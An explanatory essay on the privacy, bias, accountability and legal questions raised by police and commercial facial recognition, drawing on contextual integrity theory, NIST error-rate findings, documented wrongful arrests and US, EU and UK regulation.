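The thousands of people a camera scans without an alert have a less obvious complaint than someone police question after a false match, because nobody stops them and most never learn that software compared their faces with a list.

### A face seen in the street

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out at length in a 2010 book, offers a way to judge whether the use of the camera has wronged them. As Norval and Prasopoulou summarise it, four things define a setting's norms for information: the context (a social setting with its usual activities), the actors (those who send the information, receive it or are its subject), the type of information, and the transmission principles (the terms on which it passes from one party to another). If a new practice changes any of these, that is a sign it may violate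 privacy.

When a woman walks down a shopping street, the context is a public place where strangers mostly ignore one another. The actors are the woman and the people around her, and the information is what she looks like and roughly where she is heading. The terms are mutual and brief, because she can see who is looking at her and most of them will soon forget her. If the police add facial recognition to a camera on the street, the context stays the same, but the recipients include officers she cannot see. If the system recognises her, the information also includes her name, linked to a time and place. She has not agreed to this, and the record lasts as long as the operator keeps it.

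Introna and Nissenbaum also described a link from a person's identity to whatever else the database holds. This link can do more harm than the one from face to name. A stranger learns little from a name alone, but the name can lead to records of addresses, arrests or purchases. For instance, US immigration officers use facial recognition to find out people's immigration status, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

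Sedenberg, Wong and Chuang (2017), in *A window into the soul*, apply the theory to an imagined American shopping mall where sensors recognise faces and measure heart rate, temperature and pupil size. They note that shoppers already expect security cameras and expect guards and the police to have access to the footage. Shoppers give their names and card numbers when they buy something, but they don't expect the mall to know who they are as they walk around. With the new sensors, the mall could learn a shopper's identity and mood without any purchase, track individuals continuously and pass the data to outside analysts.

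A common objection is that a face shown in public is not private. Norval and Prasopoulou found it in a 2006 technical report on biometrics for the EU's borders, which listed as an advantage of facial photographs that they disclose only what people routinely disclose to the general public. The objection has some force, because it isn't wrong to see a pedestrian's face or for a shopkeeper to remember a thief.

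But the pedestrian shows her face without disclosing her name or her file. Norval and Prasopoulou point out that the border report moves from recognising a friend, to checking a traveller against a passport, to searching a large database, as if each step extended the one before. Introna and Wood describe showing one's face as an implicit agreement on which social order depends, since people tend to suspect anyone who hides theirs. The agreement is limited to the immediate setting, however, and most people would object if a stranger photographed them for no apparent reason. As Lynch told the Senate, Americans cannot take part in society without exposing their faces, so going outdoors is poor evidence of consent to a search.

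The scale of surveillance also matters. Donohue (2012), in *Technological Leap, Statutory Gap, and Constitutional Abyss*, argues that facial recognition combined with video differs in kind from having an officer follow a suspect, because it is cheap and keeps everything it records. She quotes a US appeals court's observation, in a satellite-tracking case, that someone who knows all of another person's journeys can work out whether that person goes to church, drinks heavily or is receiving medical treatment.

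These replies are stronger against some systems than others. A watch-list camera that immediately discards every unmatched face gives the operator almost no information about an ordinary passer-by, but one that stores the templates lets that person's movements be traced later. A buyer should ask what the system keeps, and for how long. Even a system that keeps nothing may change how people behave if they don't trust it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, cites a 2013 study in which Muslims in New York and New Jersey became less inclined to attend mosques they believed the police were watching. That study concerned police surveillance in general, so it is only indirect evidence about cameras.

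A harder problem for contextual integrity is that norms change. Sedenberg and colleagues recall that when Kodak made cameras portable in the 1880s, they were temporarily banned at beach resorts and the Washington Monument, which would now seem absurd. If people get used to facial recognition, it might come to pass a test based on their expectations. Norval and Prasopoulou think something like this helped Facebook's photo tagging, because governments and the biometrics industry had already presented the technology as an automated version of what people do anyway. Nissenbaum answers that a breach of existing norms creates only a presumption against a practice, and that we must then ask how well the old and new flows of information serve the values and purposes of the setting. Habit alone then doesn't decide the matter, but people can still disagree about the purposes of a setting such as a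 street.

### Who is easier to recognise, and who is easier to confuse

According to FaceIt's technical specification, the software "performs equally well on all races and both genders". The government's 2002 test gave reason to doubt this. Introna and Wood report that the leading systems identified an average of 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42. Performance rose by about five percentage points with each decade of age, up to age 63.

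The results for sex are less clear. According to Introna and Wood, the top systems' identification rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher for men than for women, yet the best system identified 78% of men and 79% of women. Either the best system was an exception or one of these figures is wrong. The testers could not compare races because the visa applicants were Mexican.

Givens and colleagues did compare races in 2003, using the older method based on a standard face. In Introna and Wood's account, they found Asian and African-American faces easier to recognise than white ones, and older people easier than younger ones, even with balanced databases and controls for other factors. They did not find the difference between the sexes. Introna and Wood had expected a similar result for race on theoretical grounds, because if the standard face comes mostly from the majority, minority faces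 will differ from it more and stand out.

Being easy to recognise helps people at a passport gate but can be a burden if they are on a watch list. Suppose the police list 100 people from each of two groups for unpaid fines, and all 200 walk past a camera that recognises 90 from one group and 70 from the other. Every alert is correct, but members of the first group are more likely to be stopped for the same conduct. Introna and Wood accept that nothing is lost when a match is correct, which seems too generous. They worry more about false alarms, and imagine operators storing the details of wrongly matched people just in case.

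Later tests measured false matches directly and found large differences between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results from March 2025. Among the ten best systems, the false-match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The top system's rate ranged from about 1 in 15,000 comparisons between strangers for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Missed matches varied much less.

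Introna and Wood were right to expect unequal false alarms, but these results suggest a different cause from the one they proposed, which was that minority faces stand out. NIST compares strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so a high rate of false matches means that the software is poor at telling members of that group apart. These results do not contradict those of 2003, which concerned correct matches.

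Training data is one likely cause. In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020), an explainer for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Leslie says that until very recently nearly all large sets of face images contained too many white men and too few women and people of colour. A 2011 study supports this explanation. It found that Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that balancing the data does not always equalise the results.

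The makeup of the gallery can widen the gap between groups, because a group with many members in a gallery has more potential lookalikes there. EFF notes that US mugshot databases hold disproportionate numbers of African Americans, Latinos and immigrants.

The largest ratios may be unreliable because small groups give noisy estimates, photographs from different countries may differ in camera and lighting, and a wrongly labelled picture can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. But NIST used good photographs, and some evidence suggests that the gaps widen as images get worse. Some companies have reduced the relative differences within two or three years, while others have let them grow. A buyer can therefore reasonably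 ask for error rates by group at the threshold it intends to use.

### Who answers for a wrongful arrest

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a mistaken face match. Most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the footage was visibly not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and lost her home.

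Nine is far fewer than the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the technology's help in its first five years, but it is a minimum, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that software was involved. *A Forensic Without the Science*, a study by the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, says that prosecutors already use evidence derived from face searches without giving the accused a chance to challenge it.

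The arrest of Robert Williams shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Police had surveillance video of a theft from a store, but a shadow obscured the thief's face. A facial recognition search with an image from the video produced a photograph of Williams. The police had no witnesses, so they showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. They arrested him a year after the crime without investigating his alibi.

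Everyone involved has a partial defence. The vendor can say that its software found a similar face, as designed. The keeper of the gallery supplied a genuine photograph of Williams. Whoever ran the search can call the result a lead, and the arresting officers can say they relied on the identification. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", the first of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software errors as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

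The police bear most of the responsibility for Williams's arrest because they had the power to arrest him and could have checked his alibi. Their chief at the time, James Craig, called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But blaming careless detectives can overlook the managers who let them search with such a poor image. A vendor should answer for what it tells customers about image quality and thresholds, and whoever keeps a gallery should answer for allowing its use in such searches.

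Silent technology makes all of this harder, because people cannot complain about a search they don't know about. Introna and Wood add that the public knows police officers can be prejudiced and has procedures for scrutinising them, but tends to assume that machines are neutral. They compare this to the situation of someone who cannot use a cash machine because of a disability, where nobody intended the exclusion and the person cannot appeal to the machine.

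Written rules help only if people follow them. New York's police send images to a specialist unit, which can reject poor ones, and under their policy a match is a lead and does not justify an arrest. They still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim described. In another case, a surveillance image was too poor to give results, so a detective searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because he thought the suspect looked like Harrelson.

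The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests requiring police to log every search and its outcome, and to tell defendants when a match contributed to their arrest. Police who broke these rules would risk having the evidence excluded. Telling defendants probably matters most, because they have the strongest reason to look for a mistake.

### What the law limits

The National Academies warn that facial recognition can harm privacy and civil liberties without necessarily violating current US law. Donohue found in 2012 that no federal law directly addressed it. Members of Congress have since proposed a moratorium on government use, but the specific limits on police come mainly from states and cities. The Federation of American Scientists gives these examples:

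| Place | Limit |
|---|---|
| Maryland | Police may use it only for specified serious crimes, and must tell the defence |
| Montana and Utah | Police need a warrant |
| Detroit | Police need other evidence before putting a matched suspect in a line-up |
| San Francisco and Boston | Police may not use it |
| Portland | Private businesses may not use it in public places |

General consumer law also applies. The Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its stores, partly because the company had not tested the system's accuracy. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face.

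The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places. There are exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need advance approval from a court or independent authority, and national law must permit the use. The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage.

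London's routine scanning would be hard to fit within those exceptions. British police rely on general policing powers rather than a specific statute, subject to data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police in the Court of Appeal, which held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to scan. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

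### Who has cited the report

Later authors have used the 2009 report for quite different purposes. Norval and Prasopoulou applied its central privacy argument, about linking faces to identities, to Facebook, where pictures people had shared with friends were used to build a biometric database.

Sedenberg and colleagues cite the report for the point that facial recognition from surveillance video had limited accuracy, which gave shoppers some accidental privacy. They also draw on it when they argue that internet-connected cameras allow new kinds of processing, which can bring in new actors and change who bears the risks.

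EFF cites the report twice in a white paper on police use of facial recognition, last updated in 2020. It uses the report's quotation (p. 37) from Peter Schaar, formerly Germany's data protection commissioner, who said false matches "render innocent people suspects for a time" and force them to justify themselves. EFF also repeats the report's own forecast, by then 11 years old, that highly accurate recognition in crowds was unlikely to become an "operational reality for the foreseeable future".

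These are two academic papers and an advocacy group's white paper. No known law or official AI governance document cites the report, but this is only weak evidence that officials ignored it, since laws and policy papers often leave out their academic sources.

It is easier to show that later work cites the report than that the report influenced it. The Federation of American Scientists, much like Introna and Nissenbaum, treats facial recognition as a "sociotechnical system", in which harm depends on the people using the software as well as on its errors. But Introna and Wood had already written about socio-technical networks in 2004, drawing on older work in the sociology of technology, so later authors could have found the idea elsewhere. Similarly, Norval and Prasopoulou, and Sedenberg and colleagues, take the theory of contextual integrity from Nissenbaum's 2010 book and use the report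 for particular points about faces and cameras.
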